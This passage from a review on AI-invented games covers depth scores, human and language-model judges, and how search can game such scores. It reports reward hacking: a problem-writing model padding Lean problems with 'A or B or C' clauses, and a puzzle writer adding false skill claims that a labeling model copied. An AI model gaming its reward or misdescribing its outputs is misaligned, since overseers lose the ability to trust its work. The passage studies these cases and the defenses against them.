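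To test the results, Cheng ran new trials with agents at three levels of ability. Cheng calculated the learning gain as in Learn2Play Bench, using the first three and last three attempts. Scores are percentages of the best result any agent achieved on that version of the game. For comparison, one method revised the games from their code alone, and another used automatic controllers that didn't learn between attempts.

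| Player setting | Original games | Code alone | Automatic controllers | PlayCraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 11.0 | 7.4 | 12.3 | 13.7 |
| Medium | 17.5 | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.5 |
| High | 12.4 | 16.1 | 22.3 | 34.3 |

PlayCraft's revisions raised the learning gain by 2.7, 14.0 and 21.9 points. The weakest player barely benefited, while the strongest often had little left to learn in the original games. The comparison with the other two methods suggests that reports from a player who learns help a designer, at least when the players in the final test are similar agents.

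Not every revision helped. In Robotic Arm, where the player moves cans with a gripper, the second agent made the wrist sway and varied the cans' starting positions. The strongest player's learning gain fell from 47.2 to 20.2, apparently because the changes made good technique harder to repeat without giving players more to learn.

No people took part in the tests, and Cheng says the similarity between how agents and humans learn is unverified. The measurements cover at most ten minutes of play, so they support a claim about how well a game starts, which is useful to a designer, but not a claim about its depth.

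### How far from Go?

All these systems stay close to known games or genres. GAVEL edits existing rules, and the models in the Ludax experiment had ten existing games to imitate. Mortar's games all have a character moving around a map of tiles. o1 had more freedom, but its games still fell into familiar types such as number games, card games and battles. The history of chess shows that a deep game can come from changing known ones. However, the changes to chess had to satisfy generations of players, while GAVEL keeps a change based on a few dozen seconds of weak play per player and a comparison with random moves.

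None of these papers gives evidence that an invented game is nearly as deep as Go or chess. Their results may understate what the best current models could do, because the systems that invented board games used CodeLlama, GPT-4o, o1 and two open-weight models. The system that used GPT-6.1 revised arcade games.

A much better test of the board games is already practical. Researchers could train the same kind of learning program on YavaGo and 9×9 Go for the same number of hours, save 40 copies from each run and compare the ranges of their Elo ratings. They would first have to add Go's capturing rule to Ludax, whose published grammar lacks it. If YavaGo's ratings leveled off within the first hour while Go's kept rising, it would be hard to argue that YavaGo is as deep as Go. If both kept rising, a longer run would be worthwhile.

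## Do depth scores agree with what people find worth playing?

People might not want to play YavaGo even if a learning program kept improving at it for as long as at Go. Ludi's score matched volunteers' judgments about the best of its new games, but the score combined 17 measurements. Mortar offers a more direct test because its score measures only whether a game's results rank five programs in the expected order of skill.

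Nasir and colleagues gave ten people six of Mortar's games in three pairs. For each pair, the players said which game was more interesting, more novel, more fun, more frustrating and easier to understand, and they could answer "both" or "neither". A game's preference total is its votes on the four favorable questions minus its votes on the frustration question.

| Pair | Game | τ | Fun | Frustrating | Preference total |
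|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HuntBreakout | 0.5 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| 1 | TreasureHunt | 0.4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | AllyCraft | 0.8 | 6 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | CrystalCavernsCommander | 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | MagneticProwess | 0.6 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | HeroHunt | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 16 |

The preferred game had the higher depth score in the first two pairs and the lower score in the third. A coin toss would get at least two of three pairs right half the time, so this is hardly evidence that the score predicts what people prefer. Even three correct pairs wouldn't have been conclusive, since a coin toss would get all three right one time in eight. Asking more people about the same games would help little, because the study would still cover only three pairs. A researcher would need about 30 pairs to distinguish a score that is right three times in four from a coin toss.

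The failure in the third pair is also less clear than the totals suggest. The players split 5 to 4 on fun, and half of the six-point gap comes from frustration. In all three pairs, the game with the higher τ got more votes for being frustrating. That could easily be chance, but it is also plausible that a game that separates strong players from weak ones frustrates new players because it has to punish weak play, and everyone plays weakly at first.

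### Judging a game before playing it

Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected far more opinions in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, though from people who had not played the games. The researchers wrote 121 two-player games, nearly all new variants of tic-tac-toe. In one, seven in a row wins on a 10×10 board. In others, only diagonals count, or three in a row loses. One group of 238 people judged how fair the games were, and another 246 people rated how much fun they would be, from 0 to 100. Each person thought about ten games for at least a minute each and could try out moves on an empty board. About 20 people answered each question for each game.

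Collins and colleagues report R², the share of the variation between games that a prediction accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for a useless one. Because people disagree, no prediction can be expected to reach 1. The practical ceilings are 0.82 for fairness and 0.60 for fun, which the researchers got by comparing one half of the participants with the other.

A three-part formula for fun reached 0.57. The first part is balance, which is better when both sides win equally often and draws are rare. The second is length, with very short and very long games scoring worse. The third is "reward for thinking", the share of games that a simple simulated player wins against one moving at random, which is nearly the same as what GAVEL calls strategic depth. So even a crude depth score is somewhat informative about what people expect to enjoy, at least among games similar to tic-tac-toe.

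The simulated player was deliberately weak. It looks one move ahead and favors extending its own lines, blocking its opponent's and staying near the center. When Collins and colleagues took the same three measurements from a stronger program, which searches about five moves ahead, the measurements predicted people's ratings less well. A stronger player is usually a better guide to how much there is to learn in a game. This result therefore makes it harder to use one score to measure both how much there is to learn and how appealing a game looks to people.

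### Language models as judges

If AI systems invent games in large numbers, people can't judge them all. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models the same questions about the 121 games, collecting 20 answers per game from each model.

To judge fairness, people and models estimated two probabilities, assuming that both sides play reasonably. One is d, the chance of a draw, and the other is p, the first player's chance of winning if there is no draw. Together they give the first player's expected payoff:

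payoff = (1 − d) × (2p − 1)

If d is 0.2 and p is 0.7, the payoff is 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. A fair game has a payoff of 0, and a game that the first player always wins has a payoff of 1. The researchers could work out or estimate the payoff under perfect play for 78 of the games. The table shows how well different judges matched those payoffs.

| Judge | R² with perfect play |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, reasoning in writing first | 0.38 |
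| o1 | 0.50 |
| People | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5 | 0.82 |
| MCTS program | 0.89 |

Agreement with people, by contrast, rose from GPT-4 through o1 to o3, then fell with GPT-5, although GPT-5 was closer to perfect play. This is probably because people make mistakes about new games, and o3 made similar mistakes while GPT-5 made fewer. For example, in a version of tic-tac-toe where the first player begins with two marks, the first player can always win by taking the center and a corner. The opponent has to block that diagonal, and the first player then takes a second corner, which threatens two lines at once. GPT-5 gave this game a payoff of 1, while people gave it 0.54 on average.

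The models also differed in how easily prompts could shift their judgements to a different level of play. When Collins and colleagues asked for optimal play instead of reasonable play, o3 came about as close to the correct payoffs as GPT-5. But GPT-5 was hard to steer toward a beginner's judgement.

o3 is more likely to predict whether people will think a game is unfair when they first read the rules. GPT-5 is more likely to predict what they will think after a year, because regular players eventually discover a forced win. A model that moves away from average human opinion is therefore not always a worse judge of games.

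Results for fun were less regular. Models that reasoned before answering matched people better than models that replied at once, but more advanced models weren't consistently closer. The models seem to have weighed different factors. Among six models whose reasoning the researchers could read, nearly every answer mentioned challenge and strategic richness, but the share that mentioned balance ranged from 48% to 86% across models.

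When three reasoning models answered questions about fun, only 11% to 41% of their answers, depending on the model, involved imagining the game move by move, while at least 94% compared it with a familiar game. These comparisons can mislead a model even when the rules are simple. DeepSeek R1 gave four-in-a-row on a 4×9 board only 38 out of 100, after reasoning as if the pieces stacked in columns as they do in Connect Four. Judging by resemblance is a particular weakness in a test of invention, since it should work worst on the most original games.

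### Learning from players' reviews

Two recent systems learn from players' reviews. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MeepleLM*, trained a small language model on 1,727 rulebooks and 150,000 reviews. The model reads a rulebook and writes a rating and a review as one of five types of player would. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CoBG*, expanded the data to about 2,200 rulebooks and 180,000 reviews, and built a set of models that help a designer draft, criticize and revise a game. Both teams tested their systems on the same 207 published games, which they had excluded from training.

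In the table, the error is the average distance from a game's real rating on a ten-point scale. The last column converts τ into the share of game pairs that a model orders correctly, ignoring ties.

| Model | Error | τ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeepleLM without the rulebook | 0.70 | 0.00 | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 63% |
| MeepleLM | 0.66 | 0.28 | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.30 | 0.34 | 67% |
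| CoBG's critic | 0.50 | 0.36 | 68% |

MeepleLM's error of 0.66 points is only slightly lower than the 0.70 of a version with no access to the rules. Most published games have fairly similar ratings, so a model can come close by always guessing near the average. How well a model ranks the games is more informative, and even the best model gets about a third of pairs wrong. Without any special training, GPT-5.4 does nearly as well as CoBG's critic and better than GPT-5.1, so general models may be improving at this.

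These results could overstate or understate how well the models would judge newly invented games. Only about 35 of the 207 games date from 2024 or later, so the general models' training data may have included information about many of the others. But published games have usually been playtested, so a model that can't rank them well might still be good at finding the worst of a thousand machine-made games.

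CoBG can also imitate a particular reviewer, using a profile based on that person's earlier reviews. In a test on 50 reviewers, it predicted which of two games a reviewer preferred 84% of the time, compared with 69% when using each game's actual average rating from the whole community. So a system that predicted average opinion perfectly would still be wrong about nearly a third of these individual preferences, and a single depth score probably can't do much better. Ratings can also differ greatly between groups of players. In MeepleLM's data, the party game Unspeakable Words averages 6.9 among sociable players and 2.9 among those who care most about strategy. Anyone testing whether a game is worthy of study has to decide whose opinion counts, and the strategy players' opinion seems more relevant.

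Neither system is ready to replace playtesters. Ten people preferred MeepleLM's reviews to GPT-5.1's in a blind comparison, but they were comparing pieces of writing, so the result mainly shows that MeepleLM sounds like a player. In the CoBG study, twelve participants each made one game with CoBG and one with GPT-5.4, and groups of three played them as paper prototypes. Players had to invent or vote on a missing rule 1.2 times per session with the CoBG games and 3.0 times with the GPT-5.4 games. Their willingness to play again differed much less, at 4.9 for CoBG and 4.4 for GPT-5.4. A critic of this kind can catch missing rules, such as how to break a tie, before playtesters try the game. Li and colleagues say that balance, strategic depth and long-term enjoyment remain untested.

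### From two minutes to several centuries

Much of the recent evidence about generated games comes from people who played them only briefly or not at all. In *Playfulness as Feedback for Agentic Game Development* (2026), 12 people watched video clips and said whether they would like to try the game. The 106 participants in *AI GameStore* (2026) rated games after two minutes of play. In *Movie2Game-Bench* (2026), ten people played 100 generated games, with one playthrough and one questionnaire per game.

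AI judges can agree closely with people about what is on the screen. In *GameAnything* (2026), an AI judge's scores for 40 games had a correlation of 0.87 with those of two human annotators, but the scores covered content, working features and visual presentation. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) similarly says that software can check whether a rule works as written, but that claims about players' experience need human judgement.

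First impressions matter commercially, because people who dislike their first game may not play a second. Enjoyment after five or ten games is a different quality. By then players know the rules and the novelty has worn off, but they may still have much to learn. Tic-tac-toe can entertain a child for an afternoon, while Go often confuses beginners, who may lose without understanding why.

Hassabis's phrase "worthy of study" is about what a game offers after players have learned everything obvious, so only players who have got that far can provide direct evidence of it. Much of what makes Go worth studying also comes from a community, in which each generation builds on the best ideas of the last. Somebody finds a strong opening, others learn it, and years later someone refutes it. A single player's enjoyment can't show whether a game will support this process, and the process can't be hurried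 much because the players first have to become good.

Long-run adoption is also a biased test. Reversi was on sale in London in the 1880s and spent decades as a parlor game. In the 1970s a Japanese company sold it as Othello. World championships began in 1977, and players built up a serious body of strategy. The rules had hardly changed, so much of the difference must have come from marketing and organized competition.

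Existing clubs put new games at a disadvantage. A chess player can find opponents in any large city, along with books, teachers and prize money, so someone who would learn more from a new game still has good reasons to choose chess. Publicity could also distort the result in either direction, because a game announced as AI's answer to Go would attract some players for that reason alone and put off others who dislike the idea.

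Decades of serious study are strong evidence that a game is worth studying, but neglect is only weak evidence that it isn't. A game can be worth studying without being popular. Hex has never had many players, but it has interested mathematicians since the 1940s. In 1979 David Gale showed that the impossibility of a draw in Hex is equivalent to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, an important result in topology.

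### Faster substitutes

An expert panel could give an answer within weeks. Strong players of Go, chess, Hex and other games might study a set of unfamiliar games without knowing which ones a machine had invented. They would be good at finding tricks like the copying strategy in Isolation. The organizers could test the panel by including some obscure games whose depth is already known. But experts may prefer games that reward the skills they already have. They may also misjudge unfamiliar play. Some professionals took Move 37 for a blunder even though they had studied Go all their lives, and a whole new game should be harder to judge than one move.

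Paying people to study a game for several months would give better evidence. Suppose researchers randomly assign 60 people, 20 per game, to a newly invented game, 9×9 Go and a game known to be shallow. Paying them $20 an hour to study for ten hours a week for six months would cost about $104,000 per game. Random assignment removes most of the influence of fame and existing clubs, because the players don't choose their game. Each month they play a fixed set of programs, which shows whether they are still improving.

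The most revealing result might be who keeps playing after the payments stop. As a small precedent for using such choices, Collins and colleagues had 302 people play some of their grid games against each other, with a bonus for each win. Players offered a draw tended to be more willing to refuse it if the game was fun, even when accepting was the slightly better bet. This exploratory analysis covered only 142 offers, but unlike a questionnaire, it measures what people do when playing on has a cost.

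Six months is too short to distinguish a game that people exhaust in three years from one that lasts for centuries, but it should be long enough to identify many shallow games, especially if a self-taught program studies the same games at the same time. If the players stop improving after two months and the program is no stronger than they are, the game is probably exhausted. If the program is far stronger, there is more to learn, but people may not be able to find it without a teacher.

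## Can a depth score be gamed?

Paying people to study thousands of candidate games for months each would be too expensive, so a search has to rely on a computed score. Gaming that score means raising it without making the game deeper. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps the highest-scoring games will also keep games whose scores are too high for their depth.

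### Long chains with nothing to learn

Some trivial contests have very long skill chains, in which each player beats the next at least 60% of the time. Cauwet and colleagues list several, including who was born first, who has the largest bank account number and who has the longest right foot. In the birth contest, an older person always beats a younger one, so the chain could include almost everyone alive, even though nobody can get better at the contest.

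Real games can also have absurd chains if any player is allowed. The trick in which Go players spell out their numbers and the player with the higher number resigns works in any game where players can exchange information before the result is settled. There are 2^b different b-bit numbers, so 2^b weak players can form a chain.

Czarnecki and colleagues generalized this into a theorem. They call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send n bits while a win and a loss are both still possible. For any pattern of wins and losses among 2^n players (rounded down), whether a chain, a cycle or anything else, there are players of that game who produce it. Go allows at least 1,000 bits. Tic-tac-toe allows 5.58 bits, enough for 47 players, with each pair playing twice and swapping sides. Tic-tac-toe therefore has a skill chain of at least 47, longer than the 40 levels estimated for Go among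 ordinary players.

Requiring each player to beat everyone further down the list wouldn't help, because these chains are perfectly ordered. Choosing the players sensibly does help, and Czarnecki and colleagues think people are unlikely to play this way. The risk would return if a search could choose the players as well as the rules.

### Ten-game chess and coin-chess

As with backgammon matches, the length of a chain depends on what counts as one contest. *Fixing the arbitrariness of game depth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares chess with two variants. In ten-game chess, whoever wins more of ten games wins the contest. In coin-chess, the players first flip a three-sided coin. The first player wins if it lands on one side, the second player wins if it lands on another, and they play chess only if it lands on the third.

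Suppose one player beats another in 60% of single games, with no draws. Over ten games, the stronger player has a 63.3% chance of winning at least six and a 20.1% chance of winning exactly five. If a tie counts as half a win, that player scores about 73% in ten-game chess and 1/3 + (1/3 × 0.6), or about 53%, in coin-chess.

| Game | Stronger player's score | Elo gap | Levels at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
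| Chess | 60% | 70 | 33 |
| Ten-game chess | 73% | 176 | 80 |
| Coin-chess | 53% | 23 | 10 |

The last column assumes that the players' ratings in ordinary chess span 2,300 points. In ten-game chess, a 54% chance in each game is enough to win 60% of contests, so a level is 29 rating points wide. In coin-chess, the same result takes an 80% chance, so a level is 241 points wide. All three games require the same knowledge, yet ten-game chess has eight times as many levels as coin-chess.

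One commenter suggested dividing the score by playing time. Taken literally, this overcorrects, because ten games take ten times as long as one but give only about 2.4 times as many levels. It also doesn't correct for the coin in coin-chess. A model that estimates luck separately from depth could do so, since pure chance decides two-thirds of the contests.

The post's own solution is to measure skill in units of effort. Every match has many rounds, to rule out luck. One unit is the gap between playing half-heartedly and trying one's hardest, and a game's depth is the number of these units between the worst player and the best. By this measure, chess, ten-game chess and coin-chess have the same depth.

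Commenters objected that "who is tallest" would still count as deep. If slouching makes a person 3 centimeters shorter and the tallest player is 60 centimeters taller than the shortest, height has 20 units of depth. If playing half-heartedly lowers a chess player's performance by 200 rating points, chess has fewer than 12. The post's author conceded the point and suggested also measuring how people improve over time, but didn't know how to do it cleanly.

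Measuring improvement would rule out contests decided by height or birth date, since practice changes neither, but it would still allow a contest to recite the most digits of π. The rules take one line, people can practice for years and keep improving, and a program with more computing time can always name more digits. There is always more to learn, so a high depth score would be correct, but few people would call the game worthy of study.

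### What selection does to noise

A score that is right on average can still mislead a search that keeps the highest scorer. GAVEL bases a game's "strategic depth" on how often a game-playing program beats a random player in only ten matches. If the program's true win rate is 80%, it will win all ten about 11% of the time. If 20 such games compete for one place on this score alone, there is about a 90% chance that the program will win all ten matches in at least one of them, and the search will then keep a game with an inflated score.

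GAVEL's measure of balance also comes from ten plays of each game. If there are no draws, a perfectly fair game splits 5–5 only about a quarter of the time, and a game that the first player wins 70% of the time still splits 5–5 about a tenth of the time.

Mortar's τ, which compares five players' results with their expected order, is open to the same problem. If a game involves no skill, all 120 possible orders are equally likely, ignoring ties, and exactly one matches the expected order. The table shows how many such games would score well by luck.

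| τ at least | Share of random orders | Expected number in 1,000 worthless games |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 120 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 in 120 | 42 |
| 0.6 | 14 in 120 | 117 |
| 0.4 | 29 in 120 | 242 |

AllyCraft, one of Mortar's best examples, scored a τ of 0.8. A high τ is weak evidence when a search has tried many candidates and reports only the best. This doesn't mean AllyCraft's score was luck, since the result also depends on how many games the players played and how large the gaps were.

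In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully (2023) describe how lucky scores affect searches that keep the best example of each kind. The usual method tests each candidate only once, so one that scores well by luck can keep its place against better ones indefinitely. They write that the final collection can consist mostly of candidates that perform worse than their scores suggest.

### Goodhart's law

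These problems are examples of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the law goes back to a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. Keith Hoskin reworded it and Marilyn Strathern made it popular.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes several ways a proxy can fail when a search optimizes for it. In the regressional form, the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so the highest scorers are partly lucky. Choosing basketball players by height alone is an example. In the extremal form, a proxy that works for ordinary cases fails for the unusual ones that a hard search finds. The regressional form mainly inflates the winner's score, and one can correct for this by discounting high scores. The extremal form is harder to anticipate, because the proxy may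 pass every test on ordinary games.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if a proxy makes very large errors often enough, pushing its score higher stops helping or even does harm.

A made-up example shows how a depth score can be gamed. Suppose depth follows a bell curve and a score measures it perfectly, except that one game in 10,000, regardless of depth, has a bug that adds 10 standard deviations to its score.

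- In a search of 100 games, the winner is typically about 2.5 standard deviations deeper than average. There is only a 1% chance that any of the games has the bug.
- In a search of 10,000 games, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the bug. If so, a buggy game wins, and its depth is probably close to average.
- In a search of a million games, about 100 have the bug. The winner is the deepest of those, at about 2.5 standard deviations, although the deepest game in the whole search is at nearly 5.

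The largest search does no better than the smallest, and the middle-sized one usually does worse. A pilot study of 100 games would almost certainly have revealed no problem with the score. So a score that matches people's judgments on a few dozen published games may still be a bad target for a search through millions of generated ones.

A flaw in a depth score can also lower the scores of good games. Nasir and colleagues explain that AllyCraft fell short of a perfect τ because its penalties for bad moves made the random player rank below the one that did nothing. Strategy games normally punish careless moves, but a search guided by this score would tend to avoid games that do.

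### Making a game confusing at first

PlayCraft measures learning gain as a player's score on late attempts minus their score on early ones, so a designer can raise it by making the late attempts better or the early ones worse. Suppose a player starts at 50% and reaches 70%, for a gain of 20 points. If the designer removes the labels from the buttons, the player might start at 10% and still reach 70%. The gain triples to 60 points, but the only new thing to learn is what the buttons do.

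PlayCraft aims for beginners to score far below experts, which creates an incentive to lower beginners' scores. To guard against this, Cheng required the agent that revises the games to keep them visually clear and state the goal, basic rules and controls. The agent must also build challenges on what the player can already do, instead of using unfamiliar rules to hold beginners back. Cheng then measured the gains in new runs, so they don't depend on luck in the runs that guided the revisions.

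Some of a game's learning gain can come from a harder start. In the revised version of Archery Hunting, targets retreat behind cover and offer only brief chances to shoot, so players often failed to finish their early hunts. The strongest player's learning gain rose from 10.6 to 29.8 points. Cheng attributes the game's success partly to players' progress toward finishing the hunt. The added difficulty is legitimate if players need new skills to overcome it, and the reports suggest they did, since they learned to give up hopeless chases and wait for better shots. But learning gain alone can't show whether players did badly at first because they lacked those skills or because the game confused them.

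Reporting the early and late averages separately would help, but a better test would be to give new players a one-page explanation of everything earlier players discovered. If most of the learning gain disappears, the game was either confusing or dependent on a simple trick. In a deep game such as Go, players would still have nearly everything left to learn after reading a page of advice.

### Problem generators that gamed their scores

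The clearest documented case of gaming comes from mathematics. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to write problems and another to solve them in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The solver tried each new problem eight times. The problem writer got no reward if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30%. Otherwise, the less often the solver succeeded, the higher the reward. This reward is a reasonable proxy for a problem's usefulness, since a learner gains little from a trivial or impossible problem.

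After about four million outputs, the problem writer began producing convoluted statements of the form "A or B or C". Nearly all its problems eventually took this form, compared with fewer than 10% of the original ones, and their conclusions were almost ten times as long. A likely explanation is that proving any one part is enough, so adding parts makes the solver search harder without requiring new mathematics.

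To fix this, Bailey and colleagues added a third model, the Guide, which scored each problem for clarity and for relevance to an unsolved target problem. With the Guide, the problems stayed about as short and simple as the originals. The solver was on course to solve 67.1% of the target problems, compared with 65.5% without the Guide, even though it had received fewer solvable practice problems. That 1.6-point difference is small, and the researchers advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Without the Guide, then, the problems had become much less readable, but the solver did only slightly worse.

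The Guide worked partly because people had first looked through the generated problems, found flaws and changed its instructions to penalize them. A judge like this mostly protects against faults that somebody has already noticed. The Guide didn't learn during training, and Bailey and colleagues expect that it would need to for the hardest problems.

*CompassPlay* (2026) uses a different defense, rewarding a generated problem if training on it would change the solver in roughly the same direction as training on a set of outside problems. A difficult but empty problem should therefore earn little. In the paper's coding experiments, the outside set is fixed and hidden from the problem writer. The method suits practice problems, which are meant to prepare the solver for something else. It would be less suitable for measuring the depth of a game, since Go would be just as deep if playing it taught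 people nothing else.

Language-model judges can also accept a false description. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in ACES, a system that generates programming puzzles and sorts them by the skills needed to solve them. One model wrote the puzzles and another labeled them. In a test that started from only three puzzles, the writing model began adding comments claiming that simple code required skills such as tree traversal, and the labeling model copied these claims into its labels. Most of the archive filled up, so the collection looked varied when it wasn't. The researchers fixed this by showing the labeling model only the code.

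Mortar's archive has a similar weakness. It sorts mechanics into types by function name, so a plain movement rule with "time" in its name could count as time manipulation. Its complexity measure counts function calls, assignments and return statements, so useless code can raise the score.

Ma and colleagues worried that a language model's rating would reward games that merely sound creative. They overstate their case, though, when they write that executing the code makes CreativeGame's runtime test impossible to game. The browser check is optional, and without it the system only inspects the program's text. Even with the check, a game passes if it displays a screen without errors, whether or not the player has anything worthwhile to do.

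*BenchEvolver* (2026) warns that a model that both writes and checks a task can miss hidden assumptions and superficial complexity. Its system therefore writes a new solution first, runs it, and derives the task from the result. A game has no single solution to start from, but it would be easy to have a different model judge the game.

### Which defenses work?

| Defense | What it catches | What it misses |
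|---|---|---|
| More trials | Lucky scores | Flaws in the score |
| New players after selection | Lucky scores and games tuned to the old players | Weaknesses that old and new players share |
| Several kinds of player | Games that look deep because one method plays them badly | Tricks that no player has found |
| Checking which rules come into play | Unused rules and false labels | Pointless rules that affect play |
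| A limit on the length of the rules | Padding and long lists to memorize | Short rules with endless drudgery, such as reciting π |
| People studying a random sample | Confusing or tedious games | Rare flaws and games that become dull after years |

Retesting the top-scoring games is a much more efficient way to remove lucky results than giving every game more trials. If 1,000 games all have a true win rate of 80%, the luckiest will still score about 92% when each gets 100 trials instead of 10. In a different set of 1,000 games, if 10 are good and always get a perfect τ, about 8 of the 990 worthless ones will also get a perfect τ by luck. Testing those 18 games once more would remove nearly all the worthless ones.

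Flageat and Cully describe ways to make such retesting part of the search. One existing method retests the candidate holding a place in the archive whenever a new candidate competes for that place. Their own method retests the entire archive in every round. To check the final results, they test each candidate 512 times, which would take a long time for a slow board game but would be practical for a fast one.

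Retesting doesn't correct a flaw in the score, because the flaw will produce the same high score again. New players help only if they differ from the old ones in the relevant way. For example, running the same Monte Carlo program with a different budget wouldn't have shown that Double-Step-Race is shallow.

A limit on length would have excluded some of the bloated mathematics problems, and it would also exclude a game that required players to memorize 10,000 arbitrary passwords. But the limit has to be generous. Chess needs special rules for castling and pawn captures, so a strict limit might exclude it in favor of something simpler and worse.

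To measure how often the score is wrong, the people who study the games should get a random sample of the high scorers. Todd and colleagues had experts pick out promising games from GAVEL's results. That is a sensible way to find a good game, but it can't show how often the score is wrong, because the experts had no reason to report on a typical game. The sample also needs to be fairly large. If people study 20 games and find none worthless, up to 14% of the high scorers could still be worthless, at the 95% confidence level.

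No defense in the table can reliably rule out a simple trick that nobody has found. The game will still look hard in tests with new players and extra trials, and people who study it may miss the trick too. A prize for finding one would give more people a reason to look, but a year without a winner would be only moderate evidence that the game is deep.

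## How can a program's new problems be judged new and worth solving?

An invention has to pass a test of novelty as well as depth. A search that returned Go under another name would have invented nothing, but it would pass every check against gaming a depth score because Go really is deep. There should also be some reason to think the problem deserves people's time.

### Three ways of being new

The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity, which *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) recasts as kinds of search. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity searches a space of possibilities whose rules stay fixed, and may find possibilities nobody has found before. Transformational creativity changes the space by altering or dropping one of its rules. Mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel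 lines and found new geometries.

Yavalath is a combination of old rules, and Move 37 came from exploring Go. Transformations are harder to find among games, because a game is a set of rules, and a program that changes those rules is only exploring the space of games. One candidate is Nomic, which the philosopher Peter Suber designed in 1982. A move in Nomic is a proposal to change its rules. Pell's generator could not have produced Nomic, because its grammar has options for boards, pieces and goals but none for voting on rules. A language model that writes Python has no such limit. Whether a game counts as a transformation therefore depends on which games the generator could already express.

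*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) argues that AI has outgrown Boden's categories. Transformations used to be rare and take great effort, but AI produces candidates quickly and in bulk, and people can use Boden's terms to dismiss them all as sophisticated search. That is a fair complaint about how people use the terms, but it doesn't give us another way to tell a new kind of game from a new mixture of existing ones.

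One can also argue that all invention is recombination. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) traces this idea at least to the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who collected accounts by mathematicians, scientists and composers of how their ideas came to them. These accounts are weak evidence, because people may be wrong about where their ideas come from. A stronger argument is that anything written in a fixed vocabulary, including the rules of Go, is a combination of words from that vocabulary.

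But every theorem is also a combination of letters, so calling something a combination of existing elements is informative only if the vocabulary is fixed beforehand. Ludax's published grammar lacks Go's capturing rule, so no combination of its elements gives Go. In Python, the same rule takes a few dozen lines of ordinary operations. It is more useful to ask how much an inventor had to add to the vocabulary people were already using, and whether people then used the addition for other things. A new combination of existing elements can matter too. Yavalath needed no additions to the vocabulary, yet people designed at least six more games around its principle.

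### Typical, novel and good

Graeme Ritchie, a researcher on computational creativity, proposed criteria for judging a program by what it produces. Browne applies three of them to games, asking whether a game is typical of its domain, new in it and of good quality. To check typicality, he uses the tests of fairness, decisiveness and length that he tried on Mu Torere, and he allows for adjusting them to the culture a game comes from.

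Requiring a game to be typical limits how novel it can be. Nomic would fail most tests of typicality, and GAVEL's limit on moves would reject Go. Typicality works best as a low bar that removes broken games, because a high bar would also remove the most original ones.

### Distance between lists of rules

The usual way to compute novelty is to describe every game by a list of numbers and measure how far apart the lists are. Stephenson, Soemers and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Board Game Distance*, did this for the 1,059 games then in Ludii. They used 499 features, such as the number of players, whether there are dice and how often games end in a draw. Most come straight from the rules, but 87 come from 100 random plays of each game. The researchers scaled every feature to run from 0 to 1 and compared two formulas:

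cosine distance = ½ × (1 − a·b / (|a| × |b|))

Euclidean distance = |a − b| / √499

Here a and b are the two games' lists, a·b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries.

The two formulas can rank pairs of games differently by distance. Suppose there are 100 features, each present or absent. Two simple games have two features each and share none, so their cosine distance is 0.5, the highest possible here, and their Euclidean distance is 0.2. Two complicated games have 50 features each and share 30, so their cosine distance is only 0.2, but their Euclidean distance is 0.63.

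This also happens with real games. Rock-paper-scissors and the logic puzzle Magic Square are 0.44 apart by cosine distance and 0.30 by Euclidean distance. Two large relatives of chess, Tenjiku Shogi and Chex, are 0.14 and 0.38 apart. Over all 560,211 pairs of games, the two measures have a correlation of 0.76. Stephenson and colleagues conclude that neither is better in general, and there is no benchmark to test this.

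The choice of features is a bigger problem than the choice of formula. The 499 features include 42 visual ones, such as whether the pieces look like chess pieces, and a few dozen on matters such as how fast the software runs. Whether a piece can move backward to the left counts as much as whether players have hidden information. Researchers can reweight the features, but they can't make the list complete, so the measure is least reliable for the inventions that matter most. If a program invented a mechanic unlike anything in Ludii, no feature would capture it, and the game might look closer to known games than a routine mixture of dice and mancala does.

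Similar rules also don't guarantee similar play. Adding "three in a row loses" to a four-in-a-row game changes few features but nearly all the strategy. Conversely, the game of claiming numbers that add up to 15 is equivalent to tic-tac-toe, but its rules mention sums instead of lines, so the two would be some distance apart. Features taken from play help a little, but as *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) notes, their values depend on who is playing, and random players don't use strategy.

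One could instead measure how much of the game a player has to learn afresh. Researchers could train a program on known games and see how much faster it learns the new one than a program starting from nothing. If it plays the new game well almost immediately, the game is old, whatever its rules look like. (The program would need to be good at spotting disguises, or the number game would still fool it.)

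### A variation on something the model has read?

Language models make novelty harder to check because their training data contain a huge number of small games. *ScriptDoctor* (Earle, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) describes a suspicion that generated games are at best minor variations on something the model has already seen. If a game is written in Python or JavaScript, nobody can search everything the model might have copied.

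Some researchers have used PuzzleScript, a small language for writing grid puzzles. Hundreds of designers have made thousands of games in it, and researchers know roughly which ones are public. Each game is a short text that a program can test quickly. In ScriptDoctor, a language model gets ten attempts to write a game. After each attempt, it receives the compiler's error messages and the results of a search for solutions to every level. A game succeeds if it compiles and every level has a solution of more than ten moves.

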